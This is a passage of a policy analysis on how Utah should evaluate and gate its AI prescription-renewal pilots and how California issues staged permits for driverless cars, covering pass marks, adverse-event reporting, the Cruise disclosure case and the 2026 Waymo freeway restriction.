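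To estimate the AI's overall error rate, the evaluator would have to correct for this uneven sampling. Each error found among the higher-risk drugs would count as 1.25 errors, because physicians reviewed four-fifths of those cases, while each error found among the rest would count as 45. Such a large weight makes the overall estimate unstable, so a state should spread its reviews more evenly unless it mainly wants to find dangerous errors, in which case it should concentrate on the drugs that can cause them.

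### Linking renewals to other records

A reviewer can find only errors that appear in the AI's notes. To find out what happened to patients, the state would need to match the renewals with records kept elsewhere. The table shows what each set of records could add.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Another prescriber changed the dose or added a dangerous combination | Why the treatment changed |
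| Hospital | Admissions, diagnoses and test results | Care at unconnected hospitals |
| Insurance claims | Visits to any clinic or hospital that billed the insurer | Uninsured patients and recent visits |
| Death certificate | Deaths outside the hospital | The drug's role in the death |

The cheapest step would be for Doctronic to repeat its pharmacy search 60 days after a renewal. It already checks Surescripts, the prescription network, before a renewal. If the second search showed that another doctor had replaced the drug or changed its dose, a pharmacist could call the patient to ask why.

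Insurance claims would cover more hospitals, and Utah already has a database of claims from many health insurers. Doctronic could send patients' identifying details and renewal dates to the agency that runs the database, or to a university with access to it. The agency or university would match them to hospital visits and look for diagnoses chosen in advance for each drug, such as internal bleeding for apixaban. The office says its monthly reports are not for sending identifiable patient records, so Doctronic would have to send these separately, with patient consent or another legal basis. The office would need only the counts and de-identified cases.

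Suppose 3,000 patients each receive one 90-day renewal of a blood thinner, and 1% of similar patients under ordinary care are admitted for bleeding in that time. The evaluator would expect 30 admissions. Finding 45 would be a serious warning, because chance alone would produce 45 or more less than 1% of the time. The patients might have been sicker at the start, so physicians would need to review the 45 cases before attributing the excess to the AI.

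Doctronic's pilot is probably much too small for that comparison. If blood thinners are 2% of 1,000 monthly renewals, reaching 3,000 would take more than 12 years. Linkage would still be useful because it would identify individual patients admitted for bleeding, including those whose doctors had never heard of Doctronic. Physicians could then check whether the renewal should have gone ahead.

### Near misses and the people who report them

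A near miss is an error that someone catches before it hurts anyone. During phase one, this includes every dangerous renewal that a Doctronic physician stops. Later, a pharmacist might notice a drug interaction, or a patient might see that the tablets are the wrong strength. Near misses come from the same faults as injuries and should be more common, so the state can learn from them sooner.

Utah already collects many near misses by having Doctronic analyze each disagreement between the AI and its reviewers. It should also collect reports from pharmacists and patients, especially once the AI starts sending renewals straight to pharmacies. A useful report would describe what the AI got wrong, who noticed, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

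The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* invites each applicant to outline its own plan for monitoring adverse events. That lets companies fit the plan to the product, but one company may count a pharmacist's correction as a near miss while another doesn't.

People also need to be able to report harm without putting themselves at risk. The physicians who review Doctronic's renewals work for the company, and the agreement does not protect employees or contractors who report problems to the state. A physician who approved a dangerous renewal and realized it the next day would also have professional reasons to keep quiet.

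Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation who see or make mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Utah could have a university or hospital association collect reports in the same way and forward the safety information to the office.

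The company has its own reasons not to report harm. The office can end an agreement at any time, and under the 24-hour rule a severe adverse event immediately stops the AI from acting alone. This pause protects patients, but it also gives the company a reason to classify a severe event as moderate. An outside clinician should therefore assign the severity grade. The state should also treat hiding an event as much worse than reporting one, as federal regulators did when they fined the driverless-car company Cruise for leaving details out of crash reports. Under the FDA's rules, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and Utah could adopt the same rule.

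### When the number of reports rises

Better reporting can make a pilot look more dangerous. Suppose that in January the AI contributes to 20 minor harms in 1,000 renewals, and the company learns of 10% of them and reports two. By June the company is calling patients after each renewal and learns of half the harms. The AI has also improved and contributes to only 12 harms in 1,000 renewals, 40% fewer than in January, but the company reports six, three times as many as before.

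If officials suspended the pilot because of the six reports, the company would learn to stop calling patients, but if they dismissed every increase as better detection, they could miss a real fault. Measures that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as hospital admissions in linked records, can help officials distinguish better detection from a real fault. If minor reports rise after the calls begin but admissions stay flat, better detection is the more likely explanation. If admissions rise and the patients are no sicker than before, officials should suspect the AI, even if the number of complaints has not changed.

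The state can make this easier by recording how it learned of each event and when the company changed its monitoring. It could compare January's complaints with June's and count the harms found through telephone calls separately. It could also have the company call a random sample of earlier patients, though their memories will be less reliable after five months.

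## Deciding whether to advance, stop or extend

Once a pilot has produced results, the state has to decide whether to give the AI more autonomy, keep it under the same supervision or stop. It can settle much of this in advance with stage gates and stopping rules. A stage gate is a condition that the AI must meet before it receives more autonomy or a wider scope. A stopping rule specifies the results that will end the pilot or return the AI to closer supervision. For either to work, the agreement has to state what the evaluator will measure and over how many cases, what score is good enough, and who decides.

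### Which Utah pilots have pass marks

Doctronic's agreement lists benchmarks but sets no passing scores for them. Utah later changed the case requirement from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each medication group, but still did not set a required score. If physicians agreed with only 80% of the first 250 renewals in a group, the group would still meet the case requirement, and only the office's judgment would keep it in phase one.

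Newer pilots have numerical criteria for these decisions. The first two rows below come from the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the Legion Health agreement. The last row is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's general rule for pilots that start new treatment, such as Nolla Health's.

| Pilot | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Legion Health, review before issue | First 250 requests | More than 98% agreement |
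| Legion Health, review afterwards | Next 1,000 requests | More than 99% agreement |
| Pilots that start treatment, review before issue | "Hundreds of cases" | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Legion can therefore have no more than four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000.

Doctronic's early results show that passing can depend on how agreement is defined. The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals, which would fail all three marks. Counting second opinions raises agreement to 97%, which would pass the 95% mark but fail both of Legion's. Legion's drugs and patients are different, so this comparison doesn't show which AI is better. A pilot agreement that sets a pass mark therefore also has to define whose opinion counts and whether unnecessary escalations count as disagreements.

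A strict threshold also puts pressure on reviewers. If they work for the company, as Doctronic's do, a physician considering a fifth disagreement knows that it would keep the pilot from advancing. The rule for new treatments handles this better because two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription.

Hard stops are automatic rules that block a patient or hand the case to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant or under 18. "No missed hard stops" is a strict requirement only if many patients should have triggered one. If only 10 patients out of 300 should have, catching all 10 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%. The company could test the system before launch on 300 fictional patients who should trigger a hard stop. Catching all of them would lower the upper bound to 1%.

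### Why the thresholds should come first

Even a well-defined gate lets some weak systems through by luck. An AI whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 97%, below Legion's first threshold, would still have about a 13% chance of passing on 250 cases. If the company could try again with another 250 after each failure, the AI's chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be about 34%. A stronger AI, with a true rate of 99%, would fail the first attempt through bad luck about one time in nine.

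Some retests are therefore reasonable, but the agreement should limit them. After a failure, it could require the company to identify and correct the fault, then pass a test on 500 new cases instead of 250. The AI with a true rate of 97% would have about a 7% chance of passing the retest.

Officials can also relax a gate without meaning to. After a year's work, many of the people involved will think 97% is close enough to a required 98%. The company may argue, perhaps correctly, that physicians disagree with one another at least that often. But it could have made the same argument before the pilot began, when nobody knew which threshold would help it.

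There is a case for letting the state adjust a threshold, because nobody running the first pilot of its kind knows what a reasonable score is. If reviewers reject renewals because they want a blood test that ordinary clinics rarely order, a fixed threshold could hold back a good system. The state can deal with this by applying a new threshold only to cases that arrive after the change, and by publishing the date and the reason. The office's FAQ gives neither for the switch to 250 prescriptions per medication group, though that change at least made the requirement harder to meet.

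The same applies to stopping rules. Either side may end the Doctronic agreement at any time. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement is void if the plan is inadequate. The state therefore has plenty of power to act, but no particular result requires it to. In the newer treatment pilots, a severe adverse event automatically returns every case to physician review. These pilots also need a rule for restarting, or the company and the office will have to negotiate one just after a patient has been hurt.

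Large clinical trials often use a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results on a fixed schedule and can recommend stopping. For a prescribing pilot, three people meeting every two months might be enough.

### The Medical Licensing Board's demand

Utah had no such rule in April 2026, when it had to decide whether to stop the Doctronic pilot. On April 20, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override that obligation. They also argued that patients who keep refilling a drug without reassessment can stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

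The directors of the licensing division and the AI office refused the next day. Their main reason, given in a reply on Utah Department of Commerce letterhead, was that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the state had no interest in any company's finances, and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they objected that recommendations like this one may come only from public meetings.

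Refusing to suspend phase one was defensible, because suspension would have removed little immediate risk and cut off data that both sides needed. But the board was also worried about what would happen once physicians stopped approving renewals beforehand, and phase one does not address that concern. The state could have kept the pilot running and promised not to begin phase two until the board had examined the results. It invited the board to review the pilot's data alongside the office as they became available, including concordance rates and escalations, but did not make that promise.

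The board had the better argument about the process. The signed agreement provides for sharing Doctronic's benchmark results with the state medical board, so the parties had a role for the board in mind in October 2025. Its members still learned about the program from the news in January. Board chair Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told Perrone that the state's message was essentially "no, you don't have a say in it". Perrone also reported that the five people then overseeing the program were AI specialists and that none were doctors.

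Clinicians have had a larger role since then. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. The State of Utah's presentation to the board listed the independent evaluation of Doctronic, tighter requirements on health records and continuity of care, and clearer terms on liability. Third-party evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals, and auditing firms and academic health organizations are to check the treatment pilots' decision logs.

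The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also recruits outside clinicians to read proposals. Its *Call for Reviewers* (2026) offers no pay and asks for an assessment within about a week. Reviewers usually give their views in a meeting, and written feedback is optional. Their names stay confidential unless they ask otherwise. Confidentiality may make them more candid, but without a written record nobody can check whether the office ignored a warning. The office could publish each recommendation alongside its response, without naming the reviewer.

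None of these changes gives the board a veto.

### Doctronic at the end of its first year

In July, Doctronic's executives expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to Perrone. In October, the office still listed the pilot as being in its first phase.

The first term of Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expired on October 24, 2026. Doctronic had to request an extension at least 30 days before that date, and the office had to grant or deny the request before the term expired. That day, the office's FAQ still described any continuation as "a decision this office has to make" and contained no announcement of an extension or an end. Without an extension, the relief stops and the ordinary prescribing law applies again.

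The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, although the amended Act permits two. A full extension would run to October 2027, more than three months after the Act is due to expire.

The evidence supports extending phase one, but not moving to phase two. Doctronic's published results come from a small sample, and the disagreements that the company graded were mostly mild. These results give no reason to end the pilot, especially while a physician approves every renewal, but they are far too little to justify removing that approval across nine classes of drugs. An extension would be a good time to add pass marks like those in Legion's agreement.

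*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review. One of them, August AI's, covers the same task as Doctronic's. Results from a second and third company would show whether Doctronic is typical, but Utah was adding pilots before its first prescribing AI had passed a gate.

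### Promoter and judge

The office describes its work as observing and learning, protecting the public and fostering innovation. These aims can conflict when a pilot has disappointing results, because the people who decide whether it has failed also selected the company, negotiated the contract and announced it to the press.

In January, the Utah Department of Commerce called Utah the first state "to safely evaluate autonomous AI" for these renewals, before the state had any safety results. Margaret Busse, who heads the department, praised the office for creating "a supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI", Government Technology reported. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he thought the office was neither pro-AI nor anti-AI.

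Boyd may well be right about the staff's attitude, and nothing suggests that anyone in the state government stands to make money from Doctronic, but I would worry about a reputational conflict of interest.

 Ending a pilot would mean admitting in public that the state had backed the wrong product.

The requirement that the licensing division sign each agreement is a weaker check on the office than it appears, because both belong to the Department of Commerce. Under the law that the Utah Legislature (2024) passed, the department's head also appoints the office's director. The official who publicly praised the Doctronic partnership therefore oversees both of the bodies that would have to judge it.

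Congress has separated these roles before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until a 1974 law split the agency. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. The board cannot write rules, but its conclusions are hard for the regulator to ignore.

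There are good arguments for keeping the roles together. The office's staff know the product and the contract better than an outsider would, and companies may speak more openly to people they already work with. An agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for harm it allows but rarely for treatment it delays, so it may be too cautious. Outside judges can have conflicts of interest too. Physicians could lose paid visits if AI renewals spread, which is a reason not to give the Medical Licensing Board sole control.

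A partial separation would keep most of these advantages. The office would still recruit companies, negotiate agreements and supervise pilots, but an outside panel would decide whether a company had passed its gate. The panel would need clinicians, a pharmacist and a statistician, and someone other than the office should appoint them. The office could overrule the panel, but only if it published its reasons. Utah's third-party evaluators are a step in this direction, although they need the office's approval to do the work.

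### How earlier sandboxes used their results

Utah already had a sandbox for another licensed profession. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court, which regulates lawyers, began letting approved businesses offer legal services in ways its rules would otherwise forbid. Non-lawyers could own a law firm, for example, and software could give some legal advice. The court planned a two-year pilot and later extended it to seven years.

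Participants delivered tens of thousands of services and drew roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand. That is encouraging, but many harms in law, as in medicine, don't show up in complaints. A badly drafted will, for example, may cause no trouble until the client has died.

The court later narrowed the sandbox anyway, requiring participants to show that they were doing something new and would reach Utah residents whom the legal market served poorly. By 2025 the number of participants had fallen from about 40 to about a dozen. The court was right to ask whether the program helped the people it was meant for, but it set the stricter test after businesses had already invested under the looser one. Utah's AI office could avoid this by stating in each agreement what benefit it expects.

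The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox for financial companies in 2016. Its review the following year found that about 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first group were moving toward a wider launch, and that at least 40% had received investment during or after the test. The best-known outside study is *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), by Cornelli and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements. It found that firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than firms that did not.

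These results matter if the aim is to help start-ups, but they don't show whether customers paid too much, lost savings or bought products they misunderstood. Investors may value a firm more highly simply because a regulator has accepted it. Similarly, lawmakers would learn little about patients if Utah reported how much money its AI companies had raised.

Utah should copy one safeguard from the British program, which required each firm to have an exit plan for closing its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Doctronic's agreement sets out no such plan. If the pilot ended, a patient with ten tablets left would need to know who could renew the prescription, and that person would need the AI's notes.

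### What each result should lead to

The table applies these rules to one medication group in an invented renewal pilot. Before launch, the state required 250 physician-reviewed cases, more than 98% agreement and no dangerous renewals. It also chose one measure of benefit, the number of days patients go without medicine.

| Result | Defensible next step | Step to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear pass:** 250 cases, 3 mild disagreements | Let the AI issue renewals in this group, with physicians reviewing every case afterwards | Advancing other groups or changing the law |
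| **Clear fail:** 250 cases, 9 disagreements | Keep prior review, correct the fault and retest on 500 new cases | Lowering the mark to 96% |
| **Too few cases:** 90 cases, no disagreements | Extend the pilot with prior review still in place | Treating a perfect score as a pass |
| **One serious event** | Return every affected group to prior review and have an outside clinician investigate | Dismissing the event, or ending the pilot before anyone knows the cause |
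| **Good safety, no shown benefit** | Grant one extension that includes a comparison group | Changing the law on the promise of better health |

In the third row, 90 cases without a disagreement are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3%, which is above the 2% limit. Some groups may never reach 250 cases. A group that makes up 2% of renewals would reach that number only after 12,500 renewals. At 200 renewals a month, that would take more than five years, and Utah's pilots are limited to three. In that case, the state should keep the group under physician review and exclude it from any new law.

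After a serious event, the next step depends on the cause. If the investigator finds that the renewal was correct and the harm was a known risk of the drug, the group can resume where it left off. If the AI failed to ask about a warning sign, the fault may affect every drug for which it uses the same questions. Those groups should all return to prior review and restart their counts once the fault is fixed.

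The last row is the hardest to settle because states don't usually require proof that a new service improves health before people can buy it. If the AI is as safe as ordinary care and costs $4, convenience may be reason enough to allow it. But Utah justified this pilot by promising better adherence and fewer hospital visits. If a fair comparison shows neither by the end of the extension, the office should report that to lawmakers and let them decide whether cheaper, faster renewals are worth changing the law for.

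## California's staged permits for driverless cars

California has issued permits for driverless cars in stages for more than a decade. A company must test its cars first with a trained driver at the wheel and then with the driver's seat empty before it can offer them to the public. As in Utah, most of the evidence comes from the company that wants to move to the next stage.

### From a test driver to paid rides

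Google had been testing self-driving cars on California roads for about three years when the legislature passed SB 1298 in 2012. The law put the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge. The DMV's current testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, prohibit any car from driving itself on a public road without the department's permission.

The first testing rules, from May 2014, required a person in the driver's seat. Autoblog (2014) reported that test drivers had to take a defensive driving course and that companies each needed $5 million in insurance. A one-year permit for 10 cars and 20 drivers cost $150. The permit now costs $3,600 and lasts two years.

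In 2018 the California DMV began accepting applications for cars with nobody at the wheel. One condition was that a remote operator be available to help the police whenever a driverless car was on the road (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2018). Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, received the first driverless testing permit in October 2018. The delivery company Nuro received the first deployment permit in December 2020.

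| DMV permit | Driver's seat | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | Test on public roads and carry passengers for free |
| Driverless testing | Empty | The same, without the test driver |
| Deployment | Usually empty | Offer the cars to the public |

A deployment permit has no end date and stays valid unless the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. A deployed service is therefore no longer a pilot, although the DMV can still restrict it.

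Even with a deployment permit, a company can't charge passengers until it gets a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates Uber, Lyft and limousine services. The commission created pilot programs for free rides in 2018 and a path to paid rides in 2020. Broadly, the DMV judges whether the car can drive safely, and the commission judges whether the company can look after passengers.

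This arrangement gives the public two chances to stop a bad service, but one agency can also expand a service that the other then restricts. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet during the agency's investigation.

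### Why disengagement reports misled

For years the best-known evidence on these cars came from disengagement reports. Each year, companies with testing permits reported their miles and the number of times a car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or the test driver took over for safety. In February, the California DMV (2026) released the last annual set, which covered more than 9 million test miles.

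These reports covered only testing, so a ranking based on them leaves out Waymo's paid driverless rides, which had no test driver to take over. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, made such a ranking. It gave Nuro less than 700 miles per disengagement, Waymo nearly 20,000 and Amazon's Zoox 60,000, which made Zoox look three times as good as Waymo.

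The figures also depended on where each company drove. Suppose the same software needs help once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. Two companies each test it for 100,000 miles:

| | Downtown miles | Suburban miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80,000 | 20,000 | 82 | About 1,200 |
| Company B | 20,000 | 80,000 | 28 | About 3,600 |

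Company B looks three times better with identical software, although Company A is probably learning more. (These figures are invented.)

Caution could also make a company look worse. If one company told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble and another told them to wait, the first would report more disengagements. A company could therefore improve its ranking by staying on easy roads or letting its drivers take more risk.

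The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says the department dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The industry had opposed expanding the reports and argued for their main replacement. The companies' criticism was right, although they had an obvious interest in getting rid of embarrassing figures.

Companies that test cars must now report four things each month:

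- **System failures.** The test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stopped in a traffic lane, and a person had to retrieve it or drive it away.
- **Hard braking.** The car braked sharply enough to lose at least 7 miles per hour, on a road with a speed limit of 35 or more.
- **Miles driven** in autonomous mode under each testing permit.

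The last item gives the DMV a denominator, which federal crash reporting lacks. Hard braking is also easier to check than a disengagement because the car's sensors record it. But a car may brake hard because its software detected an obstacle that wasn't there or because a child ran into the road, and only the first is a fault.

The definition of a system failure leaves the company some room for judgment. If a test driver takes over because the car is steering into a closed lane, the company might say that nothing malfunctioned. Driving mistakes like this matter at least as much as a broken sensor, and the old rules would have counted the takeover. The DMV could also ask companies to report all safety-related takeovers, without using them to rank companies. The new rules do require companies to report a system failure even if a simulation later suggests that the car would have been fine.

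### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met with the DMV and federal safety officials the next day. The DMV later said it had seen video only up to the first stop, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned what the car did next. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage about ten days after the first meeting. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

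On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver. Two days later it stopped driverless operations across the country.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had deliberately deceived regulators. Staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and staff did not describe the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

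A firm hired by Cruise had some reason to judge the company's motives leniently. The firm's finding that Cruise employees knew about the dragging before they met with officials is more credible because it hurts the client.

Three agencies then imposed penalties:

| Agency | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
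| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | Filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The last was a criminal fine under an agreement that let Cruise avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, very little for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits cost far more, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

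A permit system that gets its evidence from the permit holder depends on the company's candor and on the regulator's power to verify what the company reports. The Cruise case suggests that a company can fail to be candid even without planning to lie. Cruise's staff had the facts, the officials didn't know what to ask, and a bad video connection kept the most important fact out of the meeting. The DMV found out because another agency knew more than it did. Utah's AI office would be in a similar position if Doctronic's monthly report left out a dangerous renewal that appeared in the company's logs.

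### The rules of April 2026

The DMV adopted a much larger set of rules on April 28, 2026, some of which address the weakness that Cruise exposed. The department can now demand technical data and video after a collision or system failure, and it can suspend a permit if the company ignores a request for information. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also lets it suspend a permit for misleading information in any submission.

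Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. When there was no traffic stop, the officer also sends a copy directly to the DMV. That gives the department evidence from someone who doesn't work for the company.

Companies must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years, but there is still no minimum for data from after the collision. Cruise's car did some of its worst driving after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but it would be in a stronger position if companies had to keep it.

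Every applicant must now describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The description covers 14 subjects, including testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and how the company investigates incidents. If the company wants to run the car without a test driver, the description must also define the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to operate.

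A safety case is far more useful than a mileage total because the company has to explain why it expects the car to cope with situations it has seldom met. But the DMV asks the company to describe its evidence rather than submit all of it, which the department said "may be highly technical and voluminous". California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says this approach preserves self-certification, in which the manufacturer vouches for its own product. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review a safety case. It should do so routinely, and the experts should choose some of the claims and ask to see the data behind them.

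The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the order of the stages and the test miles each requires. California previously barred heavy vehicles, which are those rated at 10,001 pounds or more.

| Stage | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| With a test driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
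| Driverless, before deployment | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Before a major change to a driverless permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Low-speed vehicles such as campus shuttles need only 10,000 miles at each stage. A truck company may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if it reports them to California in the same way. The DMV accepts those miles only if the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions are similar enough to those the company will face in California. This is a sensible way to use evidence from elsewhere, though its value depends on how strictly the DMV judges similarity.

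**Changes that need a new application.** A company with a driverless testing or deployment permit must apply again, with an updated safety case, before it does any of the following:

- changes the level of automation
- adds a type of road, such as freeways
- raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- moves into a new area
- drops a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- adds a different make or model of vehicle
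- changes its days or hours of operation.

The law firm Covington warns that companies will have to plan around the delays this causes. The list is clear and easy to enforce, but it omits new software. A company must tell the DMV which software version it is using when it applies to test, but it could later replace the software that makes every driving decision without having to apply again, as long as none of the seven items changed. The DMV had also proposed that companies report material changes to their safety cases within ten business days, but it dropped the idea after companies complained that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome.

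Requiring 25,000 new miles for every software update would be impractical, since companies update often and some updates fix dangerous faults. A better rule would require companies to report each version and to run major ones with test drivers, or in a small part of the fleet, before using them everywhere.

### What 50,000 miles can test

*California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, says California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles. That mileage is weak evidence about crashes, even though the number sounds large.

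By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate after 50,000 miles without a crash is:

3 / 50,000 = 0.00006 crashes per mile, or 60 per million miles

Human drivers crash far less often than that. Federal figures for 2023 show about 6.1 million police-reported crashes over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 per million miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the average vehicle is in about 3.4 crashes per million miles. A crash-free record over 50,000 miles is therefore compatible with a crash rate nearly 18 times the human rate.

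Good and bad cars will also produce similar records over this distance. If crashes occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). For 50,000 miles:

| True crash rate | Expected crashes | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 0.17 | 84% |
| Twice as high | 0.34 | 71% |
| Ten times as high | 1.7 | 18% |
| Twenty times as high | 3.4 | 3% |

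A car twice as dangerous as the average human-driven car would have a clean record 71% of the time. The DMV could be fairly confident of catching a dangerous car only if it was many times worse than the average human-driven car.

Combining the two stages doesn't help much. A light vehicle needs 100,000 total miles before driverless deployment, but a test driver is there to prevent crashes during the first half, much as physicians check Doctronic's renewals in phase one.

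To bring the upper bound down to the human rate, a company would need to drive about 880,000 miles without a crash. A car exactly as safe as a human-driven one would have only a 5% chance of doing so. Even 500,000 crash-free miles, the distance required for trucks, would leave an upper bound of 6 crashes per million miles. The United States has about 1.3 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so matching the human rate for deaths would take roughly 240 million miles without one. No regulator could make that a condition of entry, because a company could drive that far only with a huge fleet already on the road.

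The company must drive the required miles and report what happened, but it doesn't need a clean record. The DMV then decides whether the testing shows that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase that Covington notes the rules don't define. The threshold is therefore closer to Doctronic's 250 prescriptions, which also had no pass mark, than to Legion Health's required rate of agreement.

The mileage requirement is better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that appears every 5,000 miles on average should appear about ten times in 50,000 miles, so a company that tests honestly will almost certainly find it, but a fault that appears every 100,000 miles has only a 39% chance of appearing. Completing the miles also shows that the company can keep a fleet running, support it remotely and report its data. The requirement is a small burden for a serious company, since a fleet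 of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could finish a stage in ten days.

The threshold makes sense as a minimum for entry. To learn more from the same miles, the DMV could set pass marks for events that happen often enough to measure, such as system failures per 1,000 miles. It could also specify how many construction zones, emergency scenes and rainy nights the testing must include. The rules require miles from throughout the operational design domain but set no minimum for each condition, so a company could still collect most of them on easy roads. Crash rates will have to be measured during deployment, which is a good reason to let fleets grow slowly at first.

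### Taking Waymo off the freeways

The 2026 rules also gave the DMV explicit power to narrow a permit. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, bar its cars from certain roads or from driving in certain weather, or require a person in the car again. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish investigating.

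The department used that power against Waymo on November 11, 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

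The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. It was also the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state over safety problems, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

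MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's freeway restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. The company can apparently still test on freeways with a driver at the wheel. In effect, the DMV moved Waymo back to the first permit stage on freeways and did not restrict its service on city streets.

Barring the cars from certain roads is a better response than revoking the permit, as long as the danger is mostly confined to those roads. It removes the cars from the place where a mistake is most likely to kill someone, such as a road worker standing behind a row of cones. Passengers keep the rest of the service, and the DMV keeps receiving data from it. A regulator may also act sooner when it doesn't have to shut down a whole company, and the DMV acted against Waymo without waiting for someone to be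 hurt.

City streets also have construction closures and police officers directing traffic. Lower speeds there make the same mistake less dangerous but not less likely. The DMV should therefore ask Waymo how often its cars enter closed areas on ordinary streets, and check the answer against police notices and reports from road crews.

A broader suspension was warranted for Cruise partly because the DMV could no longer trust what the company told it. A narrow restriction depends on the company to describe the fault accurately and show when it has fixed it. The DMV's stated reasons for restricting Waymo concern how the cars drove. Another driver's video had also made one of the incidents public, so the department could compare Waymo's account with outside evidence.

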